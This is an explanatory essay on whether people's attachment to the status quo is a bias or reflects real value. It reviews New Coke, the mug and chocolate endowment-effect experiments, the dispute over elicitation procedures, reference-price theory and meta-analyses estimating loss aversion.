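# Whether human preference for the status quo is a bias or evidence of value

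## What is in dispute: three ways to read attachment to the familiar

People tend to stay with what they already have. They keep the job, bank and insurance policy they started with, ask more to sell a possession than they would have paid for it, and sometimes refuse a change that looks like an improvement to outsiders. Economists and psychologists have studied this tendency since about 1980, mostly under the name "status quo bias", and many regard it as an error. Others think at least some of it protects things people have good reason to care about.

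In a well-known case, the Coca-Cola Company replaced the 99-year-old formula of its main drink with a sweeter one, New Coke, on April 23, 1985. Consumers had preferred the new formula in taste tests on nearly 200,000 people, according to the company's own account, *New Coke*. But customers hoarded the old drink, formed protest groups and called the company by the thousands, and after 79 days the company announced the return of the old formula as Coca-Cola Classic. Taste can't have been the only reason, since Time reported that people worried the company would "ruin a good thing" even before the new drink went on sale. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988), the paper that named the bias, reports that Classic came to outsell New Coke by three to one when both were on sale.

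It is hard to say whether the customers made a mistake, because the tests measured which of two unlabelled drinks people liked better, while the protests were about the withdrawal of a drink that many of the protesters had known all their lives. Klein (2015) writes in *Why Coca-Cola's 'New Coke' Flopped* that the company's researchers never asked tasters how they would feel if the new formula replaced the old one. A reference article from EBSCO reports instead that about 12 percent of those who favoured Coke said losing it would distress them, and that some at headquarters expected half of these people to accept the change eventually. The accounts conflict, but in both the company badly underestimated how much its customers cared about something other than taste.

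### The terms

The status quo is the state of affairs that holds now, or that will hold if the chooser does nothing. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), the philosopher Jacob Nebel defines status quo bias as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. He uses "because" to refer to motives. The belief that an option is the status quo must help produce the preference, though other considerations can contribute too, and the person need not notice any of this. One check is to ask whether the preference would go away if the person learned that the option was not the status quo. Someone who likes her flat for its light, and would pick it again from a list of unfamiliar flats, doesn't have the bias, even though she stays where she is.

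Nebel defines "bias" so that it does not imply irrationality, then argues that some status quo bias is fully rational. This neutral sense is the useful one, because a definition that implied irrationality would settle the dispute.

Researchers usually detect the bias by comparing groups. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked some subjects to imagine inheriting a sum of money and choosing among four investments. Others faced the same four investments, but with a good part of the inheritance already in one of them, and with the assurance that taxes and fees on any change were insignificant. Across a range of problems like this one, an option attracted more people when it was already in place. To convey the size of the effect, the two economists extrapolate to an election. Two candidates who would split the vote evenly as newcomers would split it 59 to 41 if one of them were the incumbent, and in a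 four-way race incumbency would lift a candidate from 25 percent to 38.5. (They offer this as a metaphor and make no claim about real elections.)

A default effect occurs when more people end up with an option because it is what they get if they do nothing. Around 1990, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between a cheap car insurance policy with a limited right to sue and a more expensive one with the full right. New Jersey made the cheap policy the default, and Pennsylvania the expensive one. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an experiment in which 23 percent of subjects bought the full right to sue under New Jersey's scheme, and 53 percent kept it under Pennsylvania's. These figures don't show why people stayed with the default. Some may have hated to lose a legal right, while others may have shown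 only inertia, which means staying put because acting takes effort, attention or a motive.

The endowment effect is the finding that people ask more to give a thing up than they would pay to get it. Economists call these two prices willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP). In some experiments people swap goods without using prices, and the effect shows up as too few swaps. Kahneman and his co-authors describe an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and saw it rise to $200 at auction. The economist now drinks a bottle occasionally, but will neither sell one at $200 nor buy another at that price. Leaving auction fees aside, this is odd, because buying looks sensible if a bottle is worth more than $200 to its owner, and selling looks sensible if it is worth less.

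Loss aversion is a proposed explanation of these findings, and people often confuse it with the findings themselves. The idea is that we judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what we have now but sometimes what we expected to have, and weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The ratio of the weight on losses to the weight on gains is called λ (lambda), so λ = 1 means no loss aversion. Kahneman and colleagues put λ at about 2 for small and moderate sums of money. A preference is reference-dependent if its direction or strength changes with the reference point.

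It is still unclear how much loss aversion explains. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed representative samples totalling 4,000 American adults and found a clear endowment effect for lottery tickets, but little evidence that it was larger in people who were more loss-averse when choosing between gambles. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias even in problems with no explicit gains or losses, such as picking the colour of a car. Evidence for loss aversion, the endowment effect or status quo bias is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other two.

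### Three readings of one refusal

Suppose someone turns down a change that, going by everything an observer can see, would leave them better off.

The refusal may be a mistake, in the sense that the person would disown it on seeing how it came about. Samuelson and Zeckhauser list several possible causes. People may overweight the drawbacks of a change, start from the current figure and adjust it too little, or persist with something because they have already put money or effort into it. A tennis player who has paid the annual club fee, for example, may play on with a painful elbow to get the money's worth. In *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues suggest that people also overestimate how much losses will hurt, because they fail to foresee how well they will cope.

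The refusal may instead be a sign of another good that the observer has left out. In Nebel's examples, the United States might be better off with the metric system, but changing over would be expensive; a contented owner of Apple computers doesn't know what life with a PC would be like; and a cyclist takes the same route every time because planning a new one is a bother. Lecture notes from Columbia University (2022) give a simple formula for such cases. An option x yields utility u(x) if it is already in place and u(x) − c if the person has to switch to it, where c is the switching cost. If the current option is worth 10, the alternative is worth 12 and c is 3, staying yields 10 and switching yields 9. The person is right to stay, but an observer who overlooks c will mistake the choice for bias.

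Knowing that an option is good can also be a reason to keep it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser model a shopper who picks at random between two untried brands with identical prospects. If the chosen brand proves reliable, the shopper has good reason to stick with it, even though an outsider would see no difference between the two. They doubted that costs and uncertainty could explain their own laboratory results, since the hypothetical problems they gave subjects mostly involved neither. But they conceded that some subjects might have assumed there was a good reason for an existing budget.

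People may also value keeping what they have for its own sake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that had to make way for a strip mine. The government offered to rebuild it in a similar valley nearby, and its specialists proposed scores of plans. The townspeople chose one extraordinarily like the old winding layout, which had developed over centuries without any plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser present this as status quo bias and think the old layout was probably very inefficient for modern life. That may well be so, but it seems at least as natural to suppose that the residents wanted their old town back rather than an efficient one. Klein reports that Coca-Cola's president, Donald Keough, similarly spoke of a "deep and abiding emotional attachment" that the company's research had failed to measure.

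Samuelson and Zeckhauser sort their explanations for status quo preference into misperceptions, psychological commitment, and rational responses to costs and uncertainty. None of these categories quite fits a person who just wants to keep what they have. Economists who take that possibility seriously use the term "normative preference" for a preference that should count when we judge how well off someone is, as opposed to one that only explains what they do.

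The readings lead to different expectations about what happens as people learn, reflect and live with a change:

| If attachment is... | With experience | On reflection | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a mistake | It shrinks as people get feedback on their choices | The person drops it on seeing that the starting point drove the choice | The person is more content than they expected to be |
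| a sign of another good | It shrinks if the alternative becomes familiar or switching becomes cheap, and otherwise stays | The person stands by the choice and can point to the cost or the quality | The person is content if the alternative proves good and the switch cost them little |
| something the person values | It survives full information and free switching | The person stands by the choice, knowing that the starting point mattered | The person misses the old thing, even if the new one is better in other respects |

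None of these tests is conclusive. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser talked to their subjects afterwards, most accepted that people in general lean towards the status quo but slightly doubted that they had done so themselves. Those who had noticed the framing said it should not make much difference. They seem to have been disowning the influence, which is decent evidence for the mistake reading in that setting. But the subjects were students choosing on paper among imaginary budgets and investments with which they had no history, so we can infer little from their answers about the German town.

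Later satisfaction is also hard to interpret. People recover from the death of a friend, but nobody infers that the friendship was not worth keeping. A good recovery is therefore evidence against a forecast of lasting misery, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the person had something worth protecting. Experience can also change what people care about, as well as correct their errors. A dealer who has sold a thousand mugs may feel no attachment to any of them because he now sees mugs as stock.

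All three readings can apply to the same person at the same time. A Coke drinker in 1985 could have overestimated how much she would miss the old formula, doubted that a sweeter drink would go as well with lunch, and cared about the drink she grew up with.

### Buying prices and selling prices

The simplest model of reference dependence for ordinary goods goes back to Tversky and Kahneman (1991), who built a theory of consumer choice on the assumption that losses have more impact than gains. In this model, a person would be equally happy to receive a good or G dollars as a gift. Each dollar counts as much as the last, and losses count λ times as much as gains.

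An owner who sells gains the price and loses the good. The lowest acceptable price is the one at which the two balance:

WTA − λG = 0, so WTA = λG.

A buyer gains the good and loses the price. If money paid counts as a loss like any other, the highest price worth paying satisfies:

G − λ × WTP = 0, so WTP = G/λ.

With G = $3 and λ = 2, the owner asks $6 and the buyer offers $1.50. The asking price is four times the offer because loss aversion raises the asking price and lowers the offer.

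However, Novemsky and Kahneman propose in *The Boundaries of Loss Aversion* that people generally don't experience money spent on a purchase as a loss, because they are giving it up as they intended. If so, the buyer offers the full G, or $3, and the selling price is only twice the buying price. In the mug experiments, owners asked roughly twice what buyers would pay. That ratio implies λ = 2 if spending doesn't feel like a loss, but only about 1.4 if it does.

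Standard economic theory has no λ in it. In that theory people value the holdings they end up with, and the starting point matters only because it makes them richer or poorer. Somebody who owns a $3 mug is richer than somebody who doesn't, but only by one mug, which is far too little to change what a dollar is worth to them. Both prices should therefore come out at about $3. Trades should also be reversible: a person who is indifferent between keeping a pen and swapping it for a mug should, once holding the mug, be indifferent about swapping back. With λ above 1, the same person would refuse both swaps. (For large goods the standard theory does allow a gap. What people can pay to keep their home has a ceiling, and what they might demand for giving it up has none.)

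The model predicts the two prices but does not determine which of them measures what the good is worth to its owner. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a survey of such models, state explicitly that "preferences" means what people do, not what they would like to do. Suppose somebody takes the $3 mug from its owner and leaves $4. The owner is $1 better off if the extra weight on the loss is a mistake, but $2 worse off if it reflects something the owner really values. If the owner asked for $6 only because replacing the mug would mean a tiresome trip to the shops, $4 is still too little, unless somebody saves them the trip. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, observe that economists widely recognise this problem but have not resolved it.

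In public policy, the answer can decide whether a reform helps or harms people. Reck and Seibold calculate that large rewards for retiring later would be justified in Germany if the pull of the official retirement age is a bias, but would lower welfare if it is a normative preference. An AI system that acts on people's preferences faces the same problem whenever somebody declines a change. It could treat the refusal as an error to correct, a response to some burden of switching that it could remove, or a wish to respect.

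## Experiments on owning and trading

It is hard to isolate why somebody refuses to sell a house or leave a job, because they usually have a history with it, know it better than the alternatives and would have trouble replacing it. Economists have tried to remove these complications by giving people an ordinary object and, a few minutes later, offering to exchange it for money or something else. If people keep an object that they got by chance and barely know, the most likely reason is ownership itself.

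### Mugs, chocolate and tokens

Jack Knetsch, an economist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, ran a simple experiment in 1989. He gave every student in one class a coffee mug as payment for filling in a questionnaire, then showed them a bar of Swiss chocolate and offered to swap. In another class he handed out the chocolate and offered to swap it for a mug. A third class chose between the two. As Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler report in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), 56 percent of the students with a free choice took the mug. In the other classes, 89 percent of those who started with a mug kept it, and 10 percent of those who started with chocolate traded it for a mug.

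If the starting item made no difference, the swap rates in the two classes of owners should have averaged one half. Suppose a share p of students prefer mugs. Then 1 − p of the mug owners and p of the chocolate owners should want to swap, and these shares average one half whatever p is. In Knetsch's classes the average was about one in ten. Effort can't explain much of this difference, because students only had to hold up a sheet of paper with the word "trade" on it, and the experimenter brought them the other item, as Plott and Zeiler (2005) describe in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*.

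Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler wanted to know whether the reluctance would persist in a market that gave people a chance to learn. They began one experiment, with 44 students at Cornell University, by running a market in tokens. The experimenters told each student on a form how much cash they would pay that student for a token, and the amount varied. Half the students owned tokens, and the other half could buy them. Each student marked on a list of prices whether they would trade at each one, and the market price was the one at which supply met demand. Over three rounds the students made 33 trades, the number that theory predicted.

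The experimenters then gave a mug, on sale at the campus bookstore for $6, to every other student and ran the same market four times. Chance had decided who got the 22 mugs, so about half should have gone to people who valued them less than someone without one did. About 11 mugs should therefore have changed hands in each round, but on average about two did. The median owner asked more than twice what the median buyer offered, and the prices did not converge over the four rounds. Pens traded somewhat more often, with four or five trades out of an expected 11.

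The tokens served as a control. If students had misunderstood the forms, haggled out of habit or found trading a nuisance, they should also have traded too few tokens.

There remained two differences between owners and buyers that had nothing to do with attachment. An owner is one mug richer, and a buyer has to find the money. To deal with both, the experimenters added a group they called choosers. Choosers owned no mug. For each price on the list, they said whether they would rather receive a mug or that amount of cash. A seller who accepts $4 goes home with $4, and a seller who refuses goes home with a mug. The same is true of a chooser. Yet their median valuations were far apart:

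| Experiment | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students, no price tags on the mugs | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, price tags left on | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers and choosers were equally rich and neither had to spend anything, so neither differences in wealth nor a shortage of cash can explain why sellers wanted about twice as much as choosers.

The simple model of buying and selling prices also helps interpret these figures. Choosers compare one gain with another, so their figure estimates G, the mug's worth as a gain, and λ comes out at 2.3 without price tags and 2.0 with them. Buyers should offer G, the same as choosers, if spending money doesn't feel like a loss, and G/λ if it does. Without price tags, G is $3.12 and G/λ is $1.37. Buyers offered $2.87, which suggests that spending hardly felt like a loss. With price tags, G is $3.50 and G/λ is $1.75.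 Buyers offered $2.00, which suggests that spending did feel like a loss. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that there was little reluctance to buy and much reluctance to sell, but the evidence is stronger for the reluctance to sell.

However, the comparison with choosers does not show that sellers were afraid of a loss. Sellers and choosers face the same final outcomes, but their roles differ in other ways. People may judge a sale by standards, such as a fair price or the price in a shop, that they don't apply when choosing between presents. A seller may also think of the mug as a gift from the experimenter, or as something the experimenter considers valuable.

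The three experimenters did not think the gap was a mistake. They wrote that training and experience were unlikely to remove it, and described endowment effects and loss aversion as "fundamental characteristics of preferences". But that does not settle whether such preferences are normative. They also stressed that the effect was instant, so it could not come from sentiment or from having learned to enjoy the object. This makes it harder to see what good reason the sellers could have had for valuing the mug more than the choosers did, since they had no memories of it and knew nothing about it that the choosers didn't.

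### The dispute over procedure

People who are asked to name a price may haggle. Experimenters usually address this with a mechanism that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. A seller writes down the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells the object at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps it.

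Suppose a seller values her mug at $4. If she writes $6 and the price drawn is $5, she keeps a $4 mug when she could have had $5. If she writes $3 and the price drawn is $3.50, she has to sell a $4 mug for $3.50. She avoids both losses by writing $4. Her figure affects whether she sells but not what she is paid, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. The same reasoning applies to buyers, who do best to write the most they would pay.

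This is easy to state but unfamiliar, since in most sales a higher asking price can bring in more money. Somebody who values the mug at $4 whether or not they own it, but treats the form as an opening bid, might ask for $6 as a seller and offer $2.50 as a buyer. The experimenter would then record a large gap that didn't come from attachment to the mug. There is good evidence that people misread the mechanism. *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation* (Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick, 2026) reports that average asking prices for an item of fixed cash value rose when the experimenters raised the top of the range from which they drew the price, although anyone who understood the rules would have ignored the range.

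Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had foreseen part of this problem. In one of their experiments they drew the price at random and told the 59 participants that their answers could not affect it. In two practice markets for tokens, the participants made 13 of 14 expected trades in one and 16 of 17 in the other. With mugs they made six of an expected 14.5 trades, and the median valuation was $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers. This contrast is evidence against simple confusion about the rules, but it is less decisive than it looks. Participants could copy a token's value from a form but had to work out for themselves what a mug was worth to them, and a habit of haggling could easily affect their answer.

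Charles Plott, an economist, and Kathryn Zeiler, a legal scholar, combined every precaution that earlier experimenters had thought necessary in *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005). They trained participants in the mechanism for eliciting prices, gave them 14 practice rounds with real money and kept their answers anonymous. In the practice rounds, participants priced lottery tickets, four of which paid a small sum for certain. When participants then priced mugs, Plott and Zeiler found no significant gap between selling and buying prices. The gap returned when they used the older procedures. They concluded that the gap was related to people's misconceptions about the task and could not be taken as evidence of loss aversion.

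Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (2011) used the new procedures and also found no gap for mugs, but a persistent one for lottery tickets. They pointed out that the practice rounds in the earlier experiment contained the same kind of gap, which Plott and Zeiler had not published. The difference between mugs and lotteries is hard to explain if good training removes misconceptions.

Plott and Zeiler reply in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010) that the lotteries were the training, so nobody had been trained before pricing them. They also found clear signs of confusion in the data of Isoni and his colleagues. Between 19 and 28 percent of participants put a wrong price on tickets that paid a fixed sum for certain, such as 20 pence, compared with 3 to 5 percent in Plott and Zeiler's own data. For tickets with an uncertain prize, 14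 percent of buying prices were at or below the worst possible outcome, compared with about 2 percent of selling prices. Plott and Zeiler conjecture that people half expect to win when they are asked to sell a ticket and half expect to lose when they are asked to buy one, in which case buyers and sellers are not really pricing the same thing.

The conjecture is plausible, but one of their arguments for it is weak. They report that the gap shrinks substantially when they leave out everyone who gave such extreme prices. But this removes the sellers who asked for the most and the buyers who offered the least, so the gap would shrink whatever its cause.

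Lotteries also seem unusual in how weakly people's buying and selling prices for them are related. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, surveyed 3,000 American adults and found at best a slight correlation between the two. If owners simply added a similar mark-up to what they would pay as buyers, the people who asked for the most should also have offered the most.

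The two groups also disagreed about why the gap for mugs had disappeared. Isoni and his colleagues suggested that the new procedures had blurred the difference between owning and not owning, since the instructions mostly used the word "offers" and both buyers and sellers had a mug in front of them. A buyer with a mug on the desk may already feel a little like its owner. Plott and Zeiler replied that stressing the roles of buyer and seller can trigger people's instinct to haggle or suggest to them that the object is valuable. Both points seem right to me, if limited, and they show how hard it is to find a neutral procedure.

 

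In *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) followed the 2005 procedures, including the training and paid practice, but sellers still asked more for a mug than buyers offered. They also used the practice rounds to identify participants who never made a choice that was bound to leave them worse off, such as asking more for a ticket than it could pay. These participants showed no sign of misunderstanding the mechanism, yet the gap appeared among them too. A gap can therefore exist without visible confusion, though confusion can also produce one. It remains unclear why the same procedures close the gap in some laboratories and not in others.

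In Knetsch's swap experiments, participants do not name a price, so they cannot misread a pricing mechanism. Plott and Zeiler accept that his result is solid and has been replicated many times, but they dispute the explanation. A student who receives a mug from the experimenter may infer that it is the better item, or may think it rude to return a gift in front of the class. When Plott and Zeiler changed the procedure to remove such influences, the reluctance to swap disappeared, even though participants still owned the objects.

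If politeness explains some of the refusals, those students did not make a mistake. They gave up a slightly better item to avoid offending somebody, which is a sensible goal. An observer who knew only that they had turned down the chocolate would attribute their choice to bias.

### What traders learn

If the endowment effect is an error, people who trade for a living should be the most likely to overcome it. The economist John List offered swaps to people at collectors' markets (*Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, 2003). Inexperienced participants were reluctant to swap one collector's item for another, while those who made six or more trades a month showed no significant reluctance. List reports that market experience plays a significant part in eliminating the effect.

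Keen traders may lack the effect because people without it are more likely to take up trading, rather than because trading removes it. To test this, List brought some participants back for four sessions, a week apart. Their reluctance to trade declined but did not disappear, which suggests that people learn, though slowly.

List suggested that experience makes traders surer of what they want or of what goods are worth. Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, doubt that this fully explains the change, because List found in a later experiment that very active card traders were also more willing to swap mugs and chocolate bars. Trading baseball cards is unlikely to have taught them what chocolate is worth. Engelmann and Hollard think the traders had overcome a fear of trading itself, such as a fear of being cheated, of giving offence or of some cost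 they hadn't thought of. People with this fear avoid the trades that would show them it was exaggerated, so a free market does little to correct it.

An experiment with 74 participants in Martinique tested the idea. In each of three rounds, lasting up to five minutes, participants received one of two goods, such as coffee or rice, and could trade with each other. Some could keep whatever they had at the end, while others could keep it only if they had swapped. Afterwards each participant received either a rewritable DVD or a packet of copy paper and could exchange it for the other in private. The average swap rate was 32 percent after free trading and 46 percent after forced trading, which is close to the 50 percent one would expect if ownership made no difference.

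The experiment was small, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Forced trading may also have made people think the experimenters wanted them to trade. Engelmann and Hollard admit this, but point out that people's decisions would still have depended on something other than the two objects.

If the result holds up, experience seems to have corrected an error rather than changed how the students relate to things. Fifteen minutes of swapping coffee for rice is unlikely to have turned them into dealers who see their possessions as stock. They had probably expected trading to be riskier or more awkward than it was. But this applies to trades with an honest experimenter. In ordinary markets strangers do sometimes cheat, so some wariness is reasonable.

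Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold only to resell, and after years of dealing, a professional may come to see almost anything that way. It would help to know how such dealers treat the cards in their private collections. A dealer who trades his stock freely but won't part with the cards he collected as a boy has learned to reserve attachment for certain things, not to regard it as an error.

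### An aversion to bad deals

Contact with markets doesn't always weaken the effect. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, Apicella and colleagues found in 2011 that people in a village popular with tourists were more reluctant to swap than people in remote areas. In *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*, Weaver and Frederick (2012) offer an explanation. They think owners mostly mind selling the object too cheaply, rather than losing it, and owners need some idea of what things cost to judge whether a price is too low.

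Suppose a mug is worth $3 to you and costs $6 in the shops. Selling it for $3 would feel like a bad deal, so you ask for more. Buying it for $3 would feel like a bargain, so you have no reason to offer less. Your selling price is therefore higher than your buying price, even if you have no attachment to the mug. The theory still includes loss aversion, but the reference point is the market price rather than what you currently own.

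The theory predicts that the gap will shrink if the market price falls to about what people think the object is worth, and that this will happen because sellers ask for less. Weaver and Frederick tested this with boxes of candy, telling some participants what a cinema charged and others what a discount store charged, and with mechanical pencils that carried different price stickers:

| Object and stated price | Average asking price | Average offer |
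|---|---|---|
| Candy, $4.00 | $2.88 | $1.54 |
| Candy, $1.49 | $1.58 | $1.20 |
| Pencil, $2.29 | $1.51 | $0.68 |
| Pencil, $0.79 | $0.82 | $0.92 |

There was a large gap with the high prices and no significant gap with the low ones. The owners had the same object in both cases, so a dislike of parting with it can't explain why the results differed.

Another of their experiments used two flavours of an expensive chocolate bar with the same price tag. People offered to pay more for the flavour they liked better ($3.59 against $2.75), but asked about the same to sell either one ($5.18 and $5.28). If the asking price reflected the pain of giving up the bar, it should be higher for the flavour they liked better.

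The theory is less convincing for swaps. Weaver and Frederick gave people either highlighter pens or straps for tidying cables and offered to exchange them. When both items carried price stickers of around $4, people tended to keep what they had been given. When the stickers said about $1, 49 percent swapped. It isn't clear that the theory predicts this result, because someone who swaps one $4 item for another gets the full market price for it and so isn't making a bad deal.

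In *A Test of Weaver & Frederick's (2012) Account of the Endowment Effect*, the research blog Data Colada describes a further test it ran online. The 321 participants first said how much they would pay for a pen. They then learned that its retail price was half, equal to or double that amount, and said what they would sell it for if they owned it. Selling prices exceeded buying prices only when the retail price was double. Of the 80 people who asked for more than they had said they would pay, 82.5 percent cited wanting to avoid a bad deal, and 18.8 percent cited a reason related to loss.

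This was a quick test with an imaginary pen, and the pattern depends on leaving out one participant who asked for 50 times what they had offered. People's explanations are also not always reliable, and "I didn't want a bad deal" may sound more sensible than "I had grown fond of the pen". Still, the answers agree with Weaver and Frederick's experiments with real goods and real money.

If they are right, many of these refusals probably are mistakes. If the owner of the $3 mug, for example, refuses an offer of $4 because shops charge $6, she keeps something worth $3 to her when she could have had $4. The shop price would be a good reason to refuse only if she could sell the mug to somebody else for more, or if she would buy a replacement after selling it. She might also object on principle to being underpaid, but it is hard to see how an experimenter who draws a price at random could be taking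 advantage of her.

### From mugs to homes

In *The Winner's Curse* (2025), Richard Thaler and the economist Alex Imas revisit the endowment effect and report that their own replications succeed. This fits earlier findings, including a review of 59 studies, cited by Weaver and Frederick, in which selling prices for ordinary market goods were nearly three times as high as buying prices. Weaver and Frederick, like Plott and Zeiler, accept that the gap exists but disagree with Thaler about its cause. Experimenters can't learn just by repeating an experiment whether owners feared a loss, disliked the price, misread the form or wanted to be polite. They have to vary these things one at a time, and when they have done so, the gap has often changed a great deal.

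It is also hard to generalize from mugs to homes. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler used mugs precisely because nobody had any history with them, and they noted that sentiment might explain why people value things they have owned for a long time. Plott and Zeiler make a similar point about houses. Somebody who has lived in a house for years has good memories of it, which add to its value for the owner but not for a buyer. They consider this an "enhancement" of the house, and a high asking price that reflects it is, in their view, no evidence of loss aversion. Outside the laboratory, one can rarely tell enhancement from loss aversion, because nearly everything people have owned for long has gained some value of this kind.

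People may start to become attached to things soon after getting them. Weaver and Frederick mention an experiment by Strahilevitz and Loewenstein (1998) in which people who had owned a mug for 20 minutes asked for more money to sell it than people who had just received one. People also offered more to get back a mug that the experimenters had taken from them. Weaver and Frederick concede that their theory doesn't explain this well. The experiment only tested attachment to a mug, though, and not to anything people had built their lives around.

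The mug experiments don't test the philosopher G. A. Cohen's claim that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist. His claim is about particular things, for which even a better replacement would not fully make up. A mug from the campus bookstore has thousands of exact copies, so an owner who loses it can buy another and be no worse off except for the price. A widow who refuses to sell the house where she brought up her children would therefore have no new reason to think she was confused if better instructions closed the gap in every laboratory, or to think she was right if students went on asking $7 for a $6 mug.

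## Measurements of loss aversion

The mug experiments leave it unclear whether owners dislike losing the mug or dislike something else about selling it. Bets on money offer a cleaner test, because people don't get attached to a particular ten-dollar bill and they know what it is worth. If losses in general weigh about twice as much as gains, people should turn down a coin toss that pays $15 for heads and costs $10 for tails, even though they would gain money on average.

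### From bets to a number

Suppose a coin toss pays G if you win and costs L if you lose, and a lost dollar counts λ times as much as a gained one. The bet is worth taking when

½G − ½λL ≥ 0, that is, when G/L ≥ λ.

Somebody who accepts 50-50 bets only when the gain is at least twice the loss has a loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 2. Researchers usually offer a series of bets and look for the point where the person stops accepting them.

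The measured degree of loss aversion, λ, depends partly on the model. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman assumed that people become less sensitive as amounts grow, so that winning x dollars is worth x^0.88 and losing them is worth −λx^0.88. On that assumption, a person who is just willing to risk $10 to win $20 has a λ of 2^0.88, or about 1.84. Their estimate of λ was 2.25, which became the standard figure. Brown, Imai and colleagues point out in a 2021 version of their review of the field that this was the median for 25 graduate students who chose among imaginary lotteries.

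People can also refuse a favourable bet for reasons unrelated to loss aversion. *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2022) describes a man who cares only about his total wealth and values each extra euro a little less than the one before. In this example, the value he places on his wealth is its square root. If he has €1,000, losing €100 hurts 1.05 times as much as winning €100 would please him. If he has only €100, it hurts 2.4 times as much, because he would be left with nothing. Economists call this risk aversion, and few would consider it a mistake.

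Much of the dispute concerns bets of a few dollars, because small bets offered to people who aren't poor can separate loss aversion from risk aversion. Winning or losing $10 on a coin toss barely changes a comfortable person's total wealth, so risk aversion gives them almost no reason to refuse good odds. Loss aversion does give them a reason, because it applies to small amounts as much as to large ones.

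### Two averages

The largest review of the evidence is *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024). A smaller review, *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018), reports a much lower estimate of loss aversion.

| | Brown and colleagues | Walasek, Mullett and Stewart |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 607 estimates from 150 articles | 19 estimates from 17 articles |
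| Studies included | Any empirical estimate of λ, including ones from stock prices and game shows | Published experiments on bets with both gains and losses, where the raw data were available |
| Source of each λ | The figure in the article | A single model, fitted afresh to the raw data |
| Average λ | 1.955 (95 percent interval 1.820 to 2.102) | 1.31 (lower bound 1.1) |

The average person would need a prize of about $19.50 to risk $10 on a coin toss according to the first review, and about $13 according to the second. The first review's interval describes only the uncertainty about the average. The estimates themselves range from 0.04 to more than 23.

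Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of studies. Walasek and his co-authors required raw data, which let them analyze every experiment the same way but excluded most of the literature. Brown and his colleagues included nearly all of the literature, so they had to accept whatever method each team had used.

Averaging can also exaggerate loss aversion, because λ cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. If one person gives losses twice the weight of gains and another gives them half the weight, their λs are 2 and 0.5. The average is 1.25, which suggests loss aversion even though the two cancel out. In the literature, Brown and colleagues found 85 cases with both a mean and a median for the same group of people. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Their statistical model allows for some of this by giving less weight to imprecise estimates, which tend to be the extreme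 ones.

They also looked for signs that researchers had left low estimates unpublished. Estimates in working papers were about 0.27 lower than those in published articles, though the difference could be due to chance. They take 1.7 as a lower bound for the true average and think 2.25 is a bit too high.

Abburu, Agarwal and Mukherjee (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches*, applied four statistical methods to each of ten datasets on even-chance bets from 686 people. The average λ was about 1.54, between the other two estimates. The methods gave similar medians for whole groups, so the choice of statistical method alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 1.3 and 2.

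All three averages are at least 1. But they come from experiments in which the experimenters chose which bets to show, and that choice strongly affects the estimates.

### How the list of bets changes the answer

In many experiments the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. In 2015 Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart varied the ranges of gains and losses. People appeared loss-averse when gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20, but not when both had the same range.

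The two psychologists had predicted this from a theory called decision by sampling, according to which people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have seen recently. For example, people might be offered a coin toss to win or lose £10. If the gains on offer run up to £40 and the losses up to £20, a £10 gain is larger than only a quarter of the gains, while a £10 loss is larger than half of the losses. The loss therefore seems bigger, and people refuse the toss. If the ranges are reversed, they should accept it.

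Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2020 that the experiment had estimated λ from different bets in different groups. When they used only the bets that all groups had seen, λ no longer differed between groups. In their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart concede the flaw but show that the groups accepted those shared bets at very different rates. Whether people accepted a bet therefore did depend on the other bets they had seen. It is less clear that the ranges of gains and losses changed how heavily people weighed losses, since they may only have changed how willing people were to bet at all.

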